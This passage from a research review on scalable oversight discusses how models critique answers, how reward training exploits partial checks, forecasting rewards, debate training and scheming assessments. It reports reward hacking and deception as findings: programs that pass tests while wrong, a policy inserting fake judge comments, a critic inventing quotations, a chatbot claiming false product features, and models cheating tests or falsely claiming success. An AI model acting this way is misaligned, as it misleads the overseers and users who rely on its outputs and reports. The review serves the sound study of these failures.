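An earlier experiment on Google's PaLM 2 models supports this second explanation. In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked models to analyse their own answers and decide whether each answer was right. Larger models did this better on arithmetic word problems. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, models of every size performed at about chance. Luo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic mistakes are often slips that a second look can catch, but that a misconception affects the check as well as the answer. They scored only the final verdict, not the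 analysis, so their measure is closer to D than to C.

The models were also poor at judging computer programs without running them. On a benchmark that included other models' answers, the best PaLM 2 model was right 54% of the time. The benchmark favoured convincing wrong answers, and current models are much more capable. But the result shows that a task can be easy to check with outside tools and still hard for a model to judge unaided. Anyone can run a program's tests in seconds or look up a common misconception, but that doesn't increase D if the model can do neither.

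The policy's ability also matters. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check each other's answers on mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The stronger the model that wrote an answer, the less likely the others were to catch its mistakes. An overseer who tests a critic on a weak policy's mistakes will therefore tend to overestimate how well it would catch a strong policy's mistakes. On harder questions, the checkers rejected more right answers but did not consistently catch more or fewer wrong ones.

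### Asking a second model

If a model cannot see its own misconceptions, a different model might. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested an inexpensive version of this idea. One model writes an answer, and a second model reads it without writing anything. The researchers calculate how surprised the second model is by the answer:

cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

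Here T is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the answer, and pₜ is the probability that the second model gave to token t. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, its perplexity is 10. A high perplexity is a warning that the answer may be wrong, and researchers can calculate it without labels.

Gorbett and Jana measured how often a wrong answer gets a stronger warning than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the exam questions in MMLU, the second model's surprise scored 0.73 on average, and the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. The difference was smaller on arithmetic problems, 0.62 against 0.58. On trivia questions without a supporting text, the first model's own uncertainty did slightly better, 0.78 against 0.75. For arithmetic, having the second model solve the problem and comparing answers worked far better, scoring 0.90 on pairs of models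 that differed clearly in accuracy, but it took more computing.

The second model did not always have to be more capable. On MMLU, the size of the capability gap made no clear difference, and some of the best pairs were models of similar size from different families. On trivia questions, a more capable second model gave better warnings, presumably because it had learned facts that the first had not. In one pair whose accuracies on trivia were only a point apart, the warnings were worse than guessing. The second model was at least as accurate as the first in every pair, so the study did not test a weaker model checking a stronger one, which is the case that matters most for scalable oversight.

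Disagreement can expose only mistakes that the two models do not share. When Davidson and colleagues compared GPT 5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash, both accepted the same false value for the S&P 500 about 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. A warning based on surprise also includes no reason, so it can contribute to D but not to C.

### Measuring the three quantities on biographies

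Having a model choose between two biographies it has written of the same person would hardly improve accuracy. The natural design is to have the model choose by its own rating and then by its critiques, and to score the results by retrieval. But if a biography makes 50 independent claims and 80% are true on average, the share of true claims will typically vary by about 6 points between drafts, so even always choosing the better draft would gain only about 3 points.

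Choosing between single claims would be more informative. Researchers could ask the model each question twice, such as which year Ana Ruiz moved to Lisbon, and keep only the questions where its answers differ. For D, the model would pick one of the two years without searching. For C, it would write an objection to each year, for instance that Ruiz was still employed in Madrid in 1962, and a person would decide which objection was more convincing. Retrieved sources would then show which year was right. Errors in the retrieved answers would usually shrink the differences between G, D and C, so researchers would need to check some of them by hand.

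The person judging the objections should not see the sources that supply the answer key. Otherwise the model could guess at errors and let the person confirm the lucky guesses, as the program did with the sums. Real overseers can look things up, so it is worth measuring C both with and without a search engine. The comparison with D is fair only if the model has the same access as the person when it makes its own choice.

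Omissions need a separate measurement. A critic can object to a wrong date that it sees in the text, but it has to recall a missing event before it can object to the omission. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a similar contrast between judging a given item and listing all the acceptable ones. For omissions, then, C depends on the model's ability to produce facts, which was the weaker ability in Davidson and colleagues' experiments. Most of the critiques in the summary experiments did point out missing information, but there the model could read the source passage. Retrieval rarely shows what a biography should have included, so somebody would have to list the essential events in advance.

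### Measuring them on forecasts

For forecasts, G is the average Brier score of the model's forecasts, D is the score when the model picks between two of them, and C is the score when the choice is based on critiques. All choices are made before the questions resolve. Lower Brier scores are better, so D should be lower than G if the model discriminates usefully.

There is little reason to expect D to be much better than G. Suppose a model forecasts 60% on one attempt and 80% on another. The lower forecast is better only if the true chance is below 70%. Choosing between them therefore means forecasting the same event again, which isn't obviously easier. Saunders and colleagues warned about this kind of task. Evaluating a plan to deal with climate change, for example, may raise economic questions that depend on predictions.

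Researchers should also compare D with the score for the average of the two forecasts. If the forecasts are 60% and 80% and the true chance is 70%, both are off by ten points, so choosing between them gains nothing, but averaging them gives the right answer.

Critiques may be more useful here than the model's own ratings, because a person can check some objections before the question resolves. For example, they can check whether a forecast relies on an outdated poll. Calculating C separately for checkable objections and for objections to the probability itself would show how much of C comes from the parts of a forecast that a person can already check.

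The main practical obstacle is the number of questions needed. Suppose the true chance is always 70%, and the model's two forecasts are 70% and 60%. Always picking the better one would improve the average Brier score by 0.005, and detecting this by the same standard as in the earlier calculation would take about 660 independent questions. It would take about 2,900 if the model picks the better forecast 74% of the time, as in the toy case, and about 16,700 if its critiques lead to the better forecast 60% of the time.

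Researchers could get quicker results by planting errors, because they wouldn't have to wait for forecasting questions to resolve. They could insert a known mistake, such as a misread poll, into the reasoning behind a forecast, then record how often the model lowers its rating and how often its critique names the mistake. They could do the same with false claims in biographies. The results would cover only the kinds of mistake they planted.

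No published study seems to have measured G, D and C together on either task. Davidson and colleagues measured generation and verification on single facts but did not measure critiques. Forecasting benchmarks measure only forecast quality. Elasky and colleagues came fairly close by comparing judges' scores with their critics' scores, but they used fully checkable tasks. The most important missing measurement is D − C for facts across several sizes of current models. It would show whether the lack of progress that Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 still holds. It would require only short answers, retrieved sources and people to judge the objections.

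## What happens when models are trained against a partial check

In most experiments so far, researchers used a check to score a model's outputs but did not train the model on those scores. If developers use the scores as a reward, training changes the outputs, and a check that was accurate on the old outputs may be inaccurate on the new ones.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs and researchers run two simple tests on each. Forty programs are correct and pass, ten are wrong but pass, and fifty are wrong and fail. The tests classify 90 programs correctly, which is accurate enough for many measurements. But if the researchers reward the model for passing, wrong programs that pass get the same reward as correct ones. The model might learn to write programs that always pass but are correct only 30% of the time. The pass rate would have doubled, while the share of correct programs fell by a quarter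 and the tests' accuracy fell from 90% to 30%.

Wen and colleagues trained a model with a reward much like this one. On their programming task, they rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This was a reasonable measure of human opinion, since its correlation with an evaluator's verdict was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators. After training, evaluators with ten minutes per program accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, even though training had not used those tests. The wrong programs also became harder to read. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often.

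The rewards in this training came from automatic stand-ins for human judgement, and the time-limited evaluators judged only the results, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model trains directly on hurried ratings. Chandna and colleagues, who found the faults in the story task, also raise problems with the programming task but did not rerun it. In a separate post, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they call their counter-evidence "not comprehensive".

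One kind of probe that reads a model's internal activity detects deliberately planted code flaws almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance when Wen and colleagues tried it on their model's wrong programs. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) interprets such a result as a failure to transfer between tasks. The model may still have some internal sign of the error that this probe missed.

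### Rewarding factual answers

A factuality checker covers more of a biography than two tests cover of a program, but it still leaves gaps. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore, which looks up an answer's claims on the web, to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They first had to cut the checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, because the model needs a score for every answer it writes during training. Their full reward has three parts:

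reward = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μW

F is the number of supported claims in the answer, and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. Changing the weights λ and μ shows the effect of each part. The figures below are averages over six benchmarks, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

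| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

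Rewarding precision and detail worked very well by the checker's measures. The model reached the highest precision in the table and made 63% more supported claims than before training. But GPT-4o usually preferred the untrained model's answers, because the new ones contained many true general statements barely related to the question. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one early version answered that he was an immigration attorney and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. F1@K would not have revealed this problem. Calculated from the table's averages with K at 64, it is about 0.68 for this model and only about 0.56 for the model with the highest win rate.

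Rewarding relevance instead of detail raised the win rate to 54.4%, with precision still 23.1 points above the untrained model's. Putting a larger weight on detail brought the padding back. With the smaller weight, doubling the number of supported claims earned only as much reward as a 0.7-point gain in precision, so part of the fall from 43.5% to 36.9% may be chance variation between training runs.

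Chen and colleagues had warned that a precision reward would produce short answers. That didn't happen in this comparison, but it did in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where the factual reward came from a small model that estimates whether each claim is true without looking anything up. On one benchmark, precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724 while recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369. On two others, a judge preferred the trained model's answers only 36.8% and 15.3% of the time. Adding a reward for covering a checklist of verified facts brought recall back to 0.681, with precision at 0.552. It's hard to predict which gap in a check a model will exploit, so a patch for the expected gap may leave the exploited one open.

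Relevance is also a matter of judgement, and a judge that notices irrelevance can still miss falsehoods. Chen and colleagues compared the reasoning model QwQ with a similar model without the same reasoning training. QwQ's precision was 13 points lower, yet GPT-4o preferred its answers 68% of the time. When Li and colleagues rewarded only coverage of the checklist, precision fell slightly on three of four benchmarks, and the judge preferred the new answers 95.0% and 81.5% of the time on the two benchmarks with a win rate. Combining the two kinds of reward therefore makes sense, but some misleading answers would satisfy both, such as the biography that places Ruiz's departure next to the cracks in her bridge, which is relevant and contains only true claims.

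Chen and colleagues used different models for the final evaluation than for the training rewards, which guards against the quirks of a particular judge but not against preferences that AI judges share. The team skipped human evaluation of the answers because of its cost.

### Rewarding forecasts

An event's outcome is useful as a reward largely because the model's writing can't influence it. If the event doesn't happen, a 90% forecast gets the same penalty whether the argument for it is persuasive or clumsy. Single outcomes are very noisy, but the noise doesn't favour any style of argument and averages out over enough questions.

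Researchers can train a model on a resolved question by giving it the question and some news from before a chosen date, asking for a probability, and scoring that probability against what happened. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had two 14-billion-parameter models write pairs of forecasts for about 9,400 Polymarket questions. They then trained each model to prefer the forecast closer to the outcome. On 2,300 later questions, one model's Brier score improved from 0.221 to 0.200 and the other's from 0.212 to 0.197. Control models trained on the same forecasts ranked at random scored 0.214 and 0.212, so most of the gain came from the outcomes rather than from reading more news.

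Preferring the forecast nearer the outcome encourages overconfidence, though, just as scoring by plain distance does. The trained models seem to make bolder forecasts. For the second model, the share of questions with an excellent score (below 0.05) rose from 23% to 33%, and the share with a terrible score (above 0.5) rose from 7.5% to 8.5%.

A few months later, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used the Brier score, with its sign reversed, as the reward. They trained the model on each question only once, in date order, because repeating questions taught it the answers. A single model trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions scored 0.199 on 1,265 later ones, compared with 0.215 before training. Adding 100,000 automatically generated questions and combining seven forecasts improved the score to 0.190, better than the 0.202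 of OpenAI's much larger o1. Polymarket's own prices did better still, scoring 0.151.

The team screened the test questions for news that gave away the outcome, but filtered the training news only by date. When training news contains leaks, the model is rewarded for finding and using them, a skill that is useless for real forecasts.

When outcomes are noisy, training on too few questions can fail to make a model more accurate. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested this on arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. A model rewarded for closeness to the right number was correct about 75% of the time after training. In another version, Levy treated each answer as the percentage chance of a yes, drew a yes or no at random, and rewarded the model for closeness to that result. After 512 examples, this model was correct about 65% of the time, no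 better than a model rewarded only for formatting its answers properly. When Levy trained models on real questions whose outcomes were known, they ended up answering 50% to every question.

Levy had more success rewarding agreement with current market prices, which removes the noise. But this trains a model to repeat a price the overseer can already see.

### How a common training step distorts probabilities

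In a note added in October 2026, Levy attributes some of the weakness of these results to how the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scales rewards. GRPO has a model make several attempts at each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The subtraction is harmless for forecasts, but the division changes which probability the training favours.

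Suppose the true chance of a yes is 80%, and half the model's attempts say 70% and half say 90%. If the answer is yes, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If it is no, they are 0.49 and 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Dividing by these figures shrinks the lesson from a no four times as much as the lesson from a yes. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove that for large groups the model is then pushed towards a distorted target:

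target for outcome k = (qₖ/σₖ) / Σⱼ(qⱼ/σⱼ)

Here qₖ is the true chance of outcome k given the evidence, and σₖ is the standard deviation of the scores if k happens (the full formula adds a small constant to each σ). In the example, yes gets 0.8/0.04 = 20 and no gets 0.2/0.16 = 1.25, so the target is 20/21.25, or about 94%. As the forecasts rise towards 94%, the imbalance grows and the target keeps rising until it reaches 100%. Bereket and Leskovec had already shown that the division causes overconfidence on yes-or-no questions. Ye and colleagues found that with more than two options, it can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between options.

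The effect is large in practice. With the division, 39.3% of the forecasts from one of Turtel and colleagues' models were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. One of the overconfident forecasts gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press event. In a controlled comparison by Ye and colleagues, the division steadily worsened the probability scores, but the option the model rated most likely was right about as often as before, so a developer who tracked only that accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

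Removing the division exposed a different problem. The reward depended on the final number and not on the explanation, and some explanations switched between English and Chinese or became gibberish. Turtel and colleagues reduced this by adding penalties for it. Penalising gibberish makes an explanation readable, but it doesn't train the model to describe how it actually arrived at its number, which an overseer checking a forecast before it resolves would want to know.

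### Finding the evidence and reporting the probability

Both of Turtel's studies gave the model its news, so the reward did not train it to find news itself. Ye and colleagues trained an agent called AlphaBet to do its own searching. It forecast the outcomes of 1,028 Polymarket events, most of them on several dates, using an archive that contained only articles available by each date. Each forecast was scored against the event's eventual outcome, which gave 3,965 training tasks.

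Such an agent can fail to find evidence, or fail to report the probability that its evidence supports. Suppose the articles in the archive together justify a forecast of 80%, the ones the agent read justify 65%, and it answers 55%. Missing evidence accounts for 15 points of the 25-point difference, and misreporting accounts for the other 10. Ye and colleagues prove that, averaged over questions, the shortfall from the best possible expected score is exactly the sum of an information gap and a reporting gap.

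On 230 events from March to May 2026, training improved the agent's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.624. These scores add up the squared errors for every option, so they run from 0 to 2, and giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771. On a second benchmark, the score improved from 0.612 to 0.528. The agent's forecasts were still less accurate than the crowd's.

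To find out which gap had shrunk, the researchers collected the articles the agent found before and after training and gave both sets to models that could not search. Every one of these models forecast slightly better from the trained agent's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one forecast better by about 0.06, so better reporting accounts for roughly four-fifths of the improvement. Part of the improvement came from a general habit that did not depend on the articles, since the trained model also forecast better by 0.035 when it read none.

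Models can perform poorly on the parts of a task that their reward leaves out. OpenForecaster, a rival system, was trained on evidence that others had already gathered, so its reward did not cover searching. When Ye and colleagues let it search, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model, and it scored worse than the untrained model on the first benchmark. Similarly, one version of AlphaBet kept notes from date to date, but the reward for each forecast gave the notes no credit for improving later forecasts. That version did slightly worse than the one without notes.

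### Rating an answer after its consequences

For advice, the nearest equivalent to waiting for an outcome is asking people to rate it after they have acted on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared this with the usual practice of asking at the end of the conversation. In the main experiment, a shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the specifications. The shopper talks to the chatbot, then buys one of three products or leaves.

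The chatbot was trained on ratings from simulated shoppers, played by a larger language model. When the shoppers rated it immediately, their satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of their choices fell below that of buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. When the shoppers rated it only after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, both satisfaction and real value rose.

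The team then tested both chatbots on 200 people. Immediately after the conversation, people gave the chatbot trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained on hindsight 3.69. After the buyers found out what they had bought, they rated the first chatbot 2.65 and the second 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second. The immediate ratings alone would have shown almost no difference between the misleading chatbot and the honest one.

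Hindsight was also a partial check. People who left without buying learned nothing more, so their ratings could not penalise a chatbot for wrongly saying that nothing was suitable.

Liang and colleagues also simulated the consequences in training, and they argue that this works even if the simulation is inaccurate. An evaluator who predicts the consequences relies on what the chatbot said, whereas the simulation can ignore it, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. But if the simulation overrates a certain kind of product, the chatbot can still get more reward by steering people towards it. In the shop, a table of specifications prevented most such errors, but a simulated election result would be just another forecast.

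### Training with a critic

Developers can also keep the immediate judgement and try to make it harder to fool. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic helps in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge supplies the reward. They used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, and kept the answers out of training to measure how far the model's reward departed from its accuracy.

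The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems itself and did not change during training. In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted the solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which saw the solution and was rewarded by the share of votes that rejected it.

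In the baseline, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall, much as in Wang's experiments with small models. The policy learned to insert comments in its solutions written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

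With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the true answers for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model rewarded with the true answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap between those two. The two-point gain is modest. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers without an answer key could not tell when to stop training the baseline.

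The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every time. The team concluded that this was probably the default result of debate training, and limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions rarely did so by the end of training, because it got no reward for agreeing. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues discuss a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

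Extra rounds of debate had made no measurable difference when researchers used debate only to judge finished answers, but they helped in training when the judge was weak. After the team prevented the judge from reasoning at length, the critic began to invent quotations from the solutions. Letting the policy reply to the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge, though the policy relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics in its replies.

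In another test, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it was trained on the true answers, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. This may have been because of the judge, which the researchers describe as noisy and stubborn. A model could therefore get much better at recognising mistakes without the overseer benefiting much.

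Researchers could run the same experiment on long factual answers by rewarding the policy through a judge and a critic and using retrieval only to measure the results. The critic would need some way to prove a claim false to a judge that can't look it up. If the judge could search, the sources it used would become part of the reward, and the researchers would need to measure accuracy with evidence the judge hadn't used.

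## Whether the findings carry over to tasks that can only be judged

The experiments described so far all used questions with answers. Developers also have to oversee work such as choosing between two research agendas, where no answer will arrive in time to be useful. Applying the findings there takes three assumptions:

1. The benefit of an oversight method changes in a regular way as answers get harder to check, so there is a trend to extend.
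2. The tasks are otherwise alike, so the trend comes from checkability and not from differences in subject, difficulty or judges.
3. Nothing new happens when the last check disappears.

All three assumptions are open to doubt, but someone who accepts them can measure how much an assistant helps people judge arithmetic, biographies and forecasts, and then extend the trend to research agendas.

### Whether there is a trend to extend

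Tasks can't be ranked on a single scale of checkability, and the debate experiments showed no clear trend. Even tasks with the same kind of check can give different results. Gorbett and Jana tested whether one model's surprise can warn of another's mistakes. On trivia questions, the warnings improved as the second model's lead in capability grew (correlation 0.63). The correlation was not statistically significant on exam questions (0.12) or arithmetic (−0.22). All three sets have answer keys, so checkability can't explain the difference.

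### Whether something new happens without a check

Redwood Research's essay on misaligned behaviour, published in April 2026, describes AI reviewers whose ratings were sometimes poorly correlated with real progress, partly because runs in which the model cheated and overstated its results accomplished less but looked better. On conceptual and writing tasks that no program can grade, the models often seemed to make little effort. An overseer who had learned from checkable tasks that impressive reports usually mean good results would be misled on these.

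The essay describes one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. The researcher gives a 70% chance that the behaviour will be much rarer within a year on comparable tasks, but expects it to persist where experts often disagree. The tasks were also unusually large and difficult, and difficulty alone can produce similar behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. Code can be tested, so the lack of a way to check the work can't be the whole explanation.

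Researchers have little direct experience of work that people cannot review at all. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from November 2025, says that people could still understand what models were doing by reading through their work, and that AI assistance saved time but was not needed for understanding. Models have become much more capable since, but most oversight experiments still use material that a patient expert could follow.

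### Work that is only hard to check for now

The best argument for extending the findings is that much of what seems impossible to check now can be checked later. If a strategy memo predicts in January that a competitor will cut its prices by June, anyone can grade that prediction in July. A software design that reviewers argue about will either work in use or fail. Developers already get some of this feedback when users complain weeks later, and they could collect more by asking users how the advice worked out. People can judge such work now and check it later, as they do with forecasts, so findings from forecasting should be a reasonable guide.

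Many commercial tasks and much experimental research fit this description, but a research agenda usually doesn't. Experts may still disagree about its value years later. A funder who picks one of two plans eventually sees how that plan turned out, but never sees what the other would have achieved.

Policy questions have the same problem. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, point out that forecasting tournaments neglect questions about the effects of policies because they can rarely be resolved. Asking for two conditional forecasts doesn't solve this. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives may still predict more COVID-19 deaths if the government mandates masks than if it doesn't, because governments are more likely to mandate them when deaths are high.

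### Substitutes for an answer that never arrives

Karger and colleagues proposed a way to score forecasts on such questions. They divide forecasters with strong records into two independent groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

The researchers first tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did resolve. Forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcome, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. In line with the bridging argument, the researchers then used the method where they had no answers to check against, to rank 13 US policies by their expected effect on COVID-19 deaths.

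The method rewards agreement, which can come from a shared mistake. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. If all three lazily answer zero, all three win the prize. Answering zero stops being a winning strategy only if the forecasters know that at least one of them will do serious work. AI judges would add a further difficulty, because different models often make the same mistakes even when they do the task thoroughly.

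Consistency checks are another substitute. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes them for cases where a right answer exists but nobody knows it, such as the value of a chess position that a program can assess better than any person. As with reciprocal scoring, researchers can validate these checks on questions whose answers later become known. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to make them more consistent, accuracy did not improve. A substitute that correlates with accuracy when it is only measured may therefore stop doing so once developers optimise for it.

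Simulation can settle counterfactual questions, though only about simulated worlds. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran computer simulations up to a certain point, gave AI models a written report of the situation, and asked what would happen next. They replayed each world up to 1,000 times with different random events to get the probability of each outcome. In one simulation, a disease spread among 5,000 people, and the models had to forecast infections if a quarter, half or nine-tenths of the population received a vaccine on day 21. The researchers could replay the same epidemic with and without the vaccine. All 23 models with complete answers did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine.

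At least one weakness appeared in both simulated and real data. The models' high-end estimates for distant dates were too low. Outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated 75th-percentile estimate no more than 25% of the time, but they exceeded the models' estimates 56% of the time in a strategy game at 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time for historical US measles cases at 20 weeks ahead. This is encouraging for simulation as a test bed, but it covers only one error made by forecasters and doesn't show whether a method for overseeing them would carry over.

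### Why questions that resolve are unusual

Even if most tasks resolved eventually, those that resolve soon enough for an experiment would be a biased sample. Paleka and colleagues note that forecasting platforms favour topics that competitive forecasters enjoy, and that test designers then keep only questions that resolve within their time limit. They found little evidence that success on current benchmarks indicates general forecasting ability. Events can also remove questions from the sample. For example, someone in 2024 could reasonably have asked what a company's revenue would be in late 2025. If the company closed early in 2025, it would get less news coverage, so a system that writes questions from news reports would be unlikely to include this question, whose answer is zero.

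Forecasters who expect little change can score well on questions that resolve early and still miss upheavals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. On these, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

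The correlations between short-term accuracy and people's estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, although the organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Short-term skill might still help with long-term questions, since accurate forecasters could reason better about them and still disagree, but the resolved questions gave almost no guidance about which side to believe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) attributes the general problem to slow feedback and a lack of good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes.

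### Validating a proxy

Bowkis and colleagues make a related argument about training AI systems to do alignment research. They distinguish the true task, which developers want a system to do, from a training proxy, a similar task that is easier to grade. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, a system could become excellent at predicting their results without learning anything about honesty.

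To find out whether skill at the proxy carries over to the true task, developers must grade the true task, but they turned to the proxy because they could not do that. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could solve this problem either by developing a theory of how training generalises that is good enough to predict the result, or by using scalable oversight to grade the true task directly.

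The second solution makes the bridging argument circular. If researchers have validated an oversight method only on partially verifiable tasks, using it to confirm that those tasks are a good proxy for purely judged ones already assumes that they are. Researchers can partly avoid this by testing the inference on tasks where experts know the answer and the overseers don't. For example, they could use results on biographies and forecasts to predict how well an assistant will help non-experts judge medical advice, then check the non-experts' judgments against doctors'. Even if the prediction were right, though, it would still be about a task that somebody can grade.

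### When many pieces of evidence share a flaw

Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on safety assessments, which estimate the probability that a new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Such an assessment combines many studies, and even if every study is sound, treating them as independent can lead to far too much confidence in the conclusion.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. Researchers run ten tests that an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all the tests rely on a mistaken theory of how models behave and that any model would pass them. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and a hundred more tests of the same kind would barely lower it.

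Tests designed by copies of the same AI system may well share such a flaw, and so may the people who review them. Bowkis and colleagues add that studies in a group can depend on each other even when no two are correlated, so checking them in pairs would not find every dependency.

Current oversight protocols have no good way to handle tasks that can only be judged. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into a chain of deductions, so a judge can reject the whole claim after finding one faulty step. But a safety assessment has no single faulty step if its only mistake is to count the same evidence ten times. Some parts of the assessment would also still be matters of judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed small model reveals about a large one.

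### The tests that Bowkis and colleagues suggest

To obtain known answers, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can grade but non-experts can't, or completed research. They propose several experiments:

- Have AI agents forecast sets of correlated events, to test whether they can combine related pieces of evidence.
- Develop oversight protocols for correlated evidence, and test whether they help non-experts on tasks with complicated dependencies.
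- Tell one AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and have a second team try to find them with AI assistance.
- Have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and score it by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them.

Forecasts of correlated events are closest to the experiments described earlier. Suppose a party has a 50% chance of winning each of two Senate seats. If the races were independent, it would have a 25% chance of winning both, but a national swing could affect both races and raise that to 40%. A forecaster could give the right probability for each race but a badly wrong one for winning both. An overseer could face the same test by judging an argument that treats the races as independent.

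Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment in FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game. They asked 24 models for the probability of an event, revealed a true fact about what happened later in the game, and asked again. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average, the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. No model beat a baseline that ignored the fact and used the frequency of similar events in other games.

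This suggests that the models combine evidence poorly, but they had also lost to such a baseline before they learned the fact, so some of the failure came from poor initial forecasts. The researchers also used low reasoning settings where they could control them. Simulations have an advantage here over real elections because researchers can replay a game a thousand times and measure how often two events occur together, whereas each set of real races has only one outcome.

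### What transfers when models are trained

If training on checkable tasks also improved work on open-ended ones, that might seem to suggest that findings carry over from one to the other. But training on the two kinds of task is hard to compare because both the prompts and the reward usually differ. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied these separately, training a model with 4 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 prompts. Some runs rewarded answers that matched an answer key, and others used a reward model trained on human preferences, without access to the key.

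| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 79.8% | 82.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 65.8% |
| Questions from many subjects | Answer key | 77.6% | 84.2% | 65.9% |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 73.7% |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 79.4% |

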